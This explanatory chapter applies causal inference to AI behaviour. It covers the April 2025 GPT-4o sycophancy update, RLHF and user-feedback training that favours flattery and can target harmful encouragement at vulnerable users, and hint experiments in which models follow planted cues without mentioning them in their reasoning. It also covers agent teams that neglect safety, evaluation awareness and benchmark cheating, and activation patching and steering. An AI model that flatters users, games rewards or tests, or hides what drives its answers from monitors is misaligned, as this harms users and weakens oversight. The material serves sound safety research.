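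Open platforms could still make it easier to study how users adapt their posts to a ranking algorithm. A feed for a small community, such as scientists in one field, might reach much of the audience its members write for. If researchers randomly assigned different ranking rules to such communities, they could see whether members began to write different posts.

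## Why live tests missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The researchers who ran the feed experiments wanted to know about people's attitudes, so they surveyed them. A company that runs an A/B test on its own product usually measures whether people like the product and keep using it. OpenAI relied on such measurements in April 2025 when it approved an update to GPT-4o, then the default language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

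### What each test measured

OpenAI finishes training its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to sample prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to answers. It also included changes to memory (what the chatbot retains about a user), fresher data and other adjustments. Before the release, the company had these results:

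| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked the new version |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some found it slightly "off" |

No test in the release process measured sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on more than 40 interviews, adds that the A/B test compared several candidates. One, called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's account and the Times's differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times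 that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss it. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the warning.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted screenshots of ChatGPT effusively praising outrageous prompts, and it told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business (CNN, 2025). OpenAI also found that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first report on the episode.

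### Approval as a proxy outcome

Nothing in either report suggests that the randomisation failed. If $A_i$ is the approval of user $i$, the A/B test estimated

$$\mathbb{E}\,[A_i(\text{new}) - A_i(\text{old})],$$

averaged over the users in the test and the days it ran. That estimate may have been accurate. But OpenAI also wanted to know whether the new version gave better answers, and it used approval as a proxy outcome, a quick measurement in place of the result it cared about.

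A causal graph shows how this can go wrong. Let $K$ be the model's competence, $F$ its flattery, $Q$ the quality of its advice and $A$ the user's approval. Competence improves advice and flattery makes it worse, so $K \to Q$ and $F \to Q$. People approve of good advice, but they also enjoy flattery whatever the advice is like, so $Q \to A$ and $F \to A$. With invented strengths for the arrows,

$$Q = K - F, \qquad A = Q + 2F = K + F.$$

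| Update | Competence | Flattery | Approval | Quality of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More competent | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| More flattering | 0 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Slightly more competent, much more flattering | +1 | +3 | +4 | −2 |

The first and second updates get the same approval, and the third gets more than either. If all earlier updates had changed only competence, approval would have tracked quality perfectly, and engineers would have had good reason to trust it. But it stops tracking quality once an update gains approval through flattery. This was more likely with the April update because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up data and then counted thumbs-up in the test.

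Experiments support both of flattery's arrows. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 804 people read about a personal conflict in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. A random half then saw an AI response that endorsed the narrator's behaviour, and the rest saw one that agreed with the community. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On seven-point scales, sycophancy increased people's belief that they were in the right by 2.04 points in the first experiment and 1.04 in the second, and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.45 and 0.49 points. But participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the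 sycophantic chatbot again.

The evidence on advice is stronger in the first experiment, which had an outside verdict, than in the second, where some participants may really have been in the right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in the version published in *Science*, which has three experiments with 2,405 participants.

The same A/B test could have detected the problem with a different measurement. Suppose OpenAI had taken one conversation from each of 1,000 users of each version and asked outsiders to mark unwarranted agreement without knowing which version they were reading. If they had found it in 5% of the old conversations and 10% of the new ones, the difference of 5 percentage points would have had a standard error of only about 1.2 points.

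Measuring approval for longer would not necessarily have helped. OpenAI said in its first report that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and approval may well fade as people tire of praise, much as Google's users learned to ignore poor ads. But HH's testers came back more often, and Cheng's participants wanted to return to the flattering chatbot. If flattery makes people rely on a chatbot, a longer test that counts visits could make the update look even better.

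An average can also hide harm to a few people. If an update makes advice 2 points better for 98% of users and 50 points worse for the other 2%, average quality still rises by almost a point. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. A test with 10,000 users per version would include about seven such people in each group, too few to show whether the update had made their condition worse.

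### Two changes that are harmful only together

OpenAI says its engineers test many small adjustments independently and then combine them into one updated model. It initially assessed that each of the April changes had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A formula from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, shows how this could happen. They analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning in which training multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by an exponential function of its reward $r(y)$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the model chooses between a flattering and a candid answer, and the flattering one has a reward lead of $\Delta$, then

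$$\text{odds of flattery after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta\Delta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the training.

Suppose the two answers start out equally likely, $\beta = 4$, and the primary signal gives the candid answer 3 points more. One change adds a thumbs signal that gives the flattering answer 2 points more. The other reduces the primary signal's margin for the candid answer from 3 points to 1. Suppose also that users approve of 70% of flattering answers and 60% of candid ones.

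| Version | Reward lead of flattery | Flattering answers | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | −3 | under 0.01% | 60.0% |
| Thumbs signal only | −1 | 1.8% | 60.2% |
| Weaker primary signal only | −1 | 1.8% | 60.2% |
| Both changes | +1 | 98.2% | 69.8% |

Testing the two changes separately would lead us to expect about 3.6% flattering answers when they are combined. The actual figure is 98.2%, so the interaction between the changes accounts for nearly 95 percentage points. Each change shifts the reward by the same amount whether or not the other is present. The interaction arises because training strongly favours the answer with the higher reward, and flattering answers have the higher reward only when both changes are made.

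Testing the whole bundle against the old version would reveal the flattery, but not which changes caused it. Removing one change at a time would show that both are necessary, since either removal lowers the rate to 1.8%. A factorial test, which compares all four versions, also measures the interaction. But engineers who looked only at the last column would miss the flattery in any of these tests, because the worst version has the highest approval. OpenAI ran an A/B test on the combined update, so bundling alone cannot explain why the company missed the flattery.

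Bundling mainly makes it harder to find the cause. Ten changes have 1,024 possible combinations, and each needs its own training run. Splitting the bundle in half may fail if two changes cause flattery only together, because they can end up in different halves, and both halves then look harmless. Testing every combination takes far more runs than testing the full bundle for flattery and, if it fails, retraining it ten times with a different change left out each time. This second procedure identifies a harmful pair, but it can miss the cause if any two of three changes are enough to produce flattery.

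### The evidence for OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI established that the April version was more sycophantic than the one before it and that its release tests did not measure sycophancy. The rollback undid all the changes at once, so it suggests that the update as a whole caused the problem but doesn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

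The Times account is more definite, saying that OpenAI's teams found the cause: they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But it describes no experiment that removed this signal and kept the other changes, and OpenAI has published none. The April changes also can't explain all of ChatGPT's flattery, because the version OpenAI went back to, called GG internally, was one of the updates that chief executive Sam Altman had called "too sycophant-y". If GG was also the control condition in the A/B test, as seems likely, the test could have measured only the additional flattery in HH. Internal comparisons may become public, because 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

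### Experiments on training with user feedback

The closest public experiment comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on one reward, the predicted probability that a user would react to an answer with a heart. They then randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

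| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model learned to end conversations early, because people often give hearts to friendly farewells. Its tone also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Rewarding approval caused these changes, since only one weight differed. The smaller increase in hearts is less certain than it looks, because the published margin of error assumes the prompts are independent, although the same person may have written many of them.

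Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, but their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, even though it predicted approval very well. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts across ten earlier chatbots.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study harmful agreement. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a language model that played people seeking advice. In one experiment, only 2% of these users rewarded encouragement of harmful wishes, such as returning to drug use. The Llama model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard sycophancy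 tests. The simulation shows that such targeting is possible, but it does not measure how often real feedback would produce it.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models trained on ratings from annotators and volunteers. They used many questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, and for each one the models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. For 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers got the higher average reward. When the reward model was used to pick the best of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but they did not test this.

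Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three openly documented models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and the mean change over all nine was close to zero. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned from example answers. These results are good evidence against a general rule that preference training makes models sycophantic. However, the models were not trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of their own conversations, so we can infer little from them about the signal that OpenAI added.

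Rating datasets also differ widely in how much they favour agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at cases where a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Users of the website Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer more often, by 23.4 points. In another dataset, annotators from five countries preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. This fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

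Replacing users with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, and trained a small model to follow or oppose each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the judge rewarded the value and 36.9% when it rewarded the opposite. Their results also support OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, with increases of 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. The profiles were synthetic, so ChatGPT's real memories could have a smaller or larger effect.

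### What OpenAI changed in its release process

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. This directly addresses the problem of measuring the wrong outcome, at least for the kinds of flattery the tests cover. Williams and colleagues' result suggests that OpenAI should also inspect real conversations, because a model can pass a general test and still flatter the few users who reward it. OpenAI's promise to take expert testers more seriously may help with problems that no test covers yet.

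OpenAI's response to the short time horizon is weaker. It said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but satisfaction is still a form of approval. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates early, which could provide more detailed feedback, although volunteers may be more enthusiastic than ordinary users. OpenAI also still had a commercial incentive to please users. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo that October set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

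Neither report commits OpenAI to testing changes in different combinations or publishing the effect of each one. OpenAI can block a harmful update without testing combinations if it measures flattery in the finished model. But to find out which changes are safe to keep, it would still have to retrain the model without some of them. Even then, a change that is harmless in one update could be harmful in the next.

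## Finding the cause of an agent's behaviour by changing its inputs and surroundings

A trained model in a simulator can face exactly the same situation twice, unlike a visitor to a website. An analyst can run the model, rewind the simulator to an earlier step, restore the same random numbers, change one thing and run the model again.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at the AI company DeepMind explained what trained agents do. The analyst writes down several causal models of an agent, works out where their predictions differ, and then changes the agent's surroundings to see which model is right. The analyst doesn't need to know anything about the network inside the agent.

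### A maze with a misleading floor

The test worlds are small grids. One is a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. DeepMind trained agent A in mazes where the floor type always indicated which side the pill was on, and agent B in mazes with all four combinations of floor type and pill side. The two agents behave alike in mazes of the kind agent A was trained on, where each turns left 99.6% of the time when the pill is on the left.

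The rule that builds the maze is a confounder, because it sets both the floor and the pill. There is also no overlap, since no matched maze has the pill on one side and the floor that goes with the other. Déletang and colleagues therefore moved the pill at random without changing the floor, and in other runs changed the floor without moving the pill. These are the effects implied by their published probabilities:

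| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the pill's side on the chance of turning that way | 0.9 points | 99.2 points |
| Effect of the floor on the chance of turning the matching way | 98.3 points | 1.2 points |

Agent A follows the floor and ignores the pill. Both strategies earned the same reward in training, so training didn't favour following the pill. Moving the pill shows only that agent A isn't looking for it. To find out what the agent uses instead, the analyst has to think of testing the floor. Thinking of the right cue to test is easy in a maze with two kinds of tile, but much harder in other environments.

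Another maze required the agent to remember a cue from the entrance. An agent with no internal memory still found the reward at least 97.7% of the time. The analysts suspected that it walked along a different wall after each cue and so used its own position as a reminder. When they pushed it to the opposite wall, its success rate fell to 10.7% after one cue and 0.4% after the other. An agent with internal memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time.

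### Telling a leader from an imitator

Two causal models sometimes make the same predictions about everything an analyst could observe. In the "mimic" world, a red agent and a blue agent each step left or right at the same moment. One leads by choosing at random, and the other usually copies it. The analyst wants to know which agent is the leader.

Let $B$ and $R$ be the steps of the blue and red agents. If blue leads, the joint distribution is $P(B)\,P(R\mid B)$, and if red leads, it is $P(R)\,P(B\mid R)$. These are two ways of writing the same joint distribution. Suppose the agents' steps match 89% of the time. Under both models, the agents go left together in 44.5% of trials and right together in 44.5%, and each kind of mismatch occurs in 5.5%. More observations would therefore not change the odds between the models.

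Now the analyst pushes the red agent to the left. If blue leads, it takes no notice and goes left half the time. If red leads, blue copies the forced step and goes left 89% of the time. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$
P(\text{blue leads}\mid do(R=\text{left}),\,B=\text{left}) = \frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.89}\approx 0.36,
$$

$$
P(\text{blue leads}\mid do(R=\text{left}),\,B=\text{right}) = \frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.11}\approx 0.82.
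$$

Déletang and colleagues report 0.361 and 0.823. (They also write that the imitator moves at random 10% of the time. Half of those moves would match by luck, so the agents should differ in only 5% of trials, and the results would be 0.34 and 0.91. The published figures fit a mismatch of about 11%.)

One push leaves a lot of doubt, but the analyst can repeat it. If red is the leader, ten pushes will typically produce nine matches and one mismatch, which lowers the probability that blue is the leader to about 2.5%. If blue is the leader, ten pushes will typically produce five matches and five mismatches, which raises that probability to about 99%.

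The calculation only compares the models that the analyst wrote down. Suppose both agents follow a signal that the analyst can't see. Pushing red would then leave blue at 50%, as if blue were the leader, and after ten pushes the analyst would be confident in the wrong answer. Pushing blue as well would reveal the mistake, because red would not follow.

### Planting a hint in a language model's prompt

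Déletang and colleagues expected their method to work on language models too, with the analyst changing the prompt instead of the maze. These models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought (CoT). This reasoning provides a second account of what caused the answer, which the analyst can check by experiment.

The usual check takes a multiple-choice question and adds a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours C. The analyst counts how often the model's answer switches to C, then reads the reasoning in those cases to see whether it mentions the hint. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) defines the effect of such a cue as

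$$
P(\text{answer}=\text{C}\mid\text{cue})-P(\text{answer}=\text{C}\mid\text{no cue}).
$$

The second term, the rate without the hint, matters because models tend to pick some options regardless of the hint, such as those listed first. If a model picks C in 40% of runs with the hint and 10% without it, the hint's effect is 30 percentage points. Up to a quarter of the C answers would have occurred anyway, and it would be wrong to treat the hint's absence from the reasoning in those runs as a flaw.

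Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they showed suggested answers and telltale patterns in the prompt changed models' answers, while the written reasoning rarely mentioned them. In 2025, Anthropic repeated the test with six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A model further trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

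Young then ran a larger version with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each hint. The five hints that consisted of added text switched the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, about a third. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

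These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 cases with two methods. The first searched for key phrases and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The second asked one model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel | Acknowledged, by single judge |
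|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods give 94.8% and 74.8%, both far above the 39% Anthropic found, although Young also used blunter hints and perhaps a newer version of the model. We can't read these figures as a trend over time. But every version of the test finds some models whose reasoning often omits a hint that changed the answer.

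In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could usually answer correctly. All eleven followed simple hints more often than chance. The rate of following a hint without mentioning it exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 points for two models and by 38 points for GPT-5.5. How often a model followed hints did not predict how often it failed to mention them.

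Dhoot and colleagues also used hints that the model had to decode, for example by working out a sum. The rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it then fell to about the baseline for most models, and to 5 points above it for GPT-5.5. One explanation is that a model that can't do the calculation in a single pass through its network has to write out the steps, where a reader can see them. Another, which the experiment can't rule out, is that models are less inclined to follow a hint that takes work to decode. The first explanation would be more reassuring for anyone who monitors the reasoning, because even a model that was trying to follow the hint would have to write out the steps.

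### Incomplete or false?

Written reasoning that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short text can't list everything that influenced a large network, so the reasoning may be true but incomplete.

If selection causes a model to leave a hint out of its reasoning, asking again should sometimes produce reasoning that mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90% for one small model, but under 50% for two others. When the hint was hidden in metadata or visual marks, further attempts hardly raised this chance for any of the three models. Selection therefore explains some omissions, mainly when the hint is a professor's opinion.

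The other evidence treats the reasoning as a mediator between the hint and the answer. Let $p(h,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer when the prompt has hint status $h$ (1 with the hint, 0 without) and the model continues from reasoning $c$. Write $c_0$ for reasoning produced without the hint and $c_1$ for reasoning produced with it. Then

$$
\text{direct effect}=p(1,c_0)-p(0,c_0),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(0,c_1)-p(0,c_0).
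$$

To measure the indirect effect, the analyst removes the hint from the prompt and pastes in the reasoning that the hint produced. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% with neither the hint nor the reasoning, 35% with only the hint, and 30% with only the reasoning. The direct effect is then 25 points and the indirect effect 20. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects above zero for the professor hint in all three small models and on all three question sets, even though the pasted reasoning did not mention the professor. Their automatic judge was poor at detecting mentions, but related tests gave the same result on cases where the reasoning contained no words from the hint.

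This is good evidence against the view that the reasoning is only added after the model has decided. It is less reassuring for someone who reads the reasoning to predict what the model will do next. The reader sees an argument for C, with no sign that the model would have argued for another answer if the prompt had not mentioned a professor. Whether we call that argument false or incomplete, it took the experiment to show that removing one sentence changes the answer.

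### Editing ordinary prompts

Planted hints are convenient because the analyst knows the suspected cause in advance. Stated reasoning can also be unfaithful without them, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found signs of this on ordinary questions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system to look for the causes of odd behaviour in real conversations. It samples 30 responses to a prompt, picks out something unexpected, and has an AI agent test 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, again with repeated samples.

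In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 was explaining a short program with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function returns numbers from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made this error in only 1 of 30. The obvious explanation is that the names misled the model.

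But like the GPT-4o update, that single edit changed several things at once. The new names are shorter as well as less suggestive, and they make the program look more abstract, so the agent tried other names. The error persisted with `upper` and `lower` and largely disappeared with `multiplier` and `offset`, which are long but don't suggest a range.

A language model usually gives varying answers to the same prompt, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that an edit had an effect. Repeated sampling gives stronger evidence, but differences can still arise by chance. If a behaviour occurs half the time whatever the prompt, its rate in two sets of 30 responses will differ by more than 25 percentage points in about one comparison out of 20. An agent that tries ten edits that have no effect would then have a 40% chance of finding at least one such difference. Karvonen and colleagues count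 an edit as effective only if it changes the rate by at least 50 points, which would almost never happen by chance.

Some outputs are too unstable for this kind of explanation. Almost any edit to a prompt might change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. The edit causes the change, but we learn nothing from it about other prompts, so Karvonen and colleagues filter out such cases. They also asked other models to predict, from the transcript alone, which edits would matter. Three tools for reading the target model's internal activations did not improve the predictions.

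### Why a team of agents can act less safely than one

An agent's surroundings can include other agents. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams served business goals better but ethical goals worse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) looked for the reason by changing how the teams were organised.

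In their main task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most \$1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety target meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at \$4,000 each and discharging the rest at \$500 each costs \$1,445 per patient.

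In one condition, a single agent did the whole job, and in the other, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the resulting programs caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

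Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. An agent that had written its own module correctly might never run the whole program, or might see the failures and treat them as another agent's job.

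Across all five models, the single agent's programs caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's. Among runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 3.9 points. These three behaviours therefore account statistically for $(24.1-3.9)/24.1=84\%$ of the gap.

That 84% is weaker evidence than the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structure but not the testing, so a run with more careful agents might include more tests and also produce a better program for other reasons. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome. It had to support every label with a quotation, but the outcome could still have influenced its labels in doubtful cases.

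The changes to the teams are better evidence, because they are interventions. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the main ones on a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between page views and avoiding misinformation. The table shows the average gain in the safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
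| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety document from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| *Single agent instead of a team* | *24.1* | *12.4* |

The safety lead had authority to change any file, and the document set out the safety requirements for the whole system before work began. Only the two together helped reliably, and on the recommender they closed about two thirds of the average gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help on either task, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

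In some sepsis teams, every programmer was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw. This did not reliably close the gap, but naming a single lead usually did. If the teams had only lacked a reminder about safety, telling all eight programmers should have worked at least as well. The result fits diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group tend to leave a shared duty to one another.

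Testing, noticing and fixing account for much less of the gap on the recommender, only 16%, and that share is not statistically significant. Agents in teams rarely noticed the misinformation, and naming a lead made little difference on its own. Something else must lower the teams' safety scores there, but the study doesn't identify it.

### From the test world to deployment

A cause that affects behaviour in a test may be weaker or absent where people use the system. The results differed even between these two tasks. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on sepsis and the smallest, 3 points, on the recommender. Someone who tested it only on the recommender would have expected its teams to be about as safe as a single agent. All five models were versions of Claude, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

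The hint experiments have a similar weakness. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models identically worded information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool that the model appeared to have called. When an answer followed the preference, the model's reasoning was less likely to mention the tailoring if the information had come through the tool. This held for all 15 models, with differences of 8 to 77 percentage points. Agents get much of their information through tools, so tests that put every hint in the user's message may make their reasoning look more complete than it is.

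Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In one of Gema and colleagues' conditions, Kimi K2.6's reasoning showed signs of this in 14.1% of cases. Removing those cases barely changed the results, but this check misses any case where the model recognises the test without writing so in its reasoning.

In DeepMind's grid worlds, analysts deliberately varied an agent's surroundings. The agent collected 96.5% of its rewards in ordinary tests, where the reward was always in the southern part of a room. When the analysts moved the reward, its success rate fell to 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. They could test every direction because there were only four. A company that wants to know whether a safety lead would help its own agents can at least compare them with and without one on its own tasks, using the tools and documents the agents will have in practice.

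## Finding the cause of a language model's behaviour by changing its internal activations

A language model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would for ordinary users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely did anything wrong in those runs. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, treats this as a sign that awareness can influence behaviour.

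A model may misbehave less often when it voices suspicion that a scenario is artificial. This correlation can't establish that suspicion reduces misbehaviour, because an obviously artificial scenario could cause both the suspicion and the better behaviour. Suppose half the scenarios are crude, with opportunities for blatant wrongdoing, and half are subtle. The model voices suspicion in 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones. It misbehaves in 1% of the crude ones and 11% of the subtle ones, whether or not it has voiced suspicion. Misbehaviour then occurs in 2% of the runs with voiced suspicion and 10% of the runs without it, even though suspicion has no effect on behaviour.

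A model also does not write down everything it has detected. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Experimenters can change the prompt. In a test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding one line about a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. But it is much harder to write a line that removes the suspicion an artificial scenario creates. Experimenters can instead change the model's internal state and leave the scenario as it is.

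### Copying a state from one run into another

An analyst with access to a language model's parameters knows every equation in it and can replace any of them, whereas nobody knows the equation that relates a web page to a person's click. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes the list through a series of layers that update it. The analyst can stop at any layer, overwrite some of the numbers and let the calculation continue, but finding out what the numbers represent is hard.

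Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. Suppose an analyst wants to know how a model completes "The capital of France is":

1. The analyst runs the model on this prompt and saves the activations. "Paris" has a probability of 0.8.
2. The analyst runs it on an altered prompt, "The capital of the country is". "Paris" now has a probability of 0.2.
3. The analyst repeats the altered run but overwrites the activations of one component with the saved ones. The probability rises to 0.5.

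The component restores half the difference:

$$\frac{0.5-0.2}{0.8-0.2}=0.5.$$

The component is a mediator between the prompt and the answer, as the written reasoning was in Zaman and Srivastava's experiment. The rise from 0.2 to 0.5 is the indirect effect, which passes through the component. The direct effect takes every other route. To measure it, the analyst runs the original prompt with the component set to its state from the altered prompt, then subtracts 0.2 from the resulting probability of "Paris".

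In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, an early application of this idea to language models, Vig and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in versions of GPT-2. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains their method with the prompt "The nurse said that". The analyst changes "nurse" to a word with an explicit gender, such as "man", and measures how the balance between "he" and "she" shifts. The analyst then passes on only the change in a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to measure how much of the shift goes through that head. Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects added up to approximately the total effect, which surprised them because the network is far from linear.

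Effects don't always add up this neatly. In the example above, suppose the analyst also puts the altered state into the original run and "Paris" stays at 0.8. The direct effect is then 0.6, the whole difference, even though the component restored half of it in the other test. This can happen when a backup component supplies the same information. An analyst who only removes components one at a time would conclude that neither component matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, names redundant pathways as one reason strict tests of necessity are hard to pass. Researchers usually address this by patching in both directions and changing several components together, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly.

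### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Steering adds a fixed direction to the activations instead of copying a state from another run. If $h$ is the list of numbers for a token at some layer and $v$ is a direction, the analyst replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h+\alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens whatever $v$ represents, and a negative one suppresses it.

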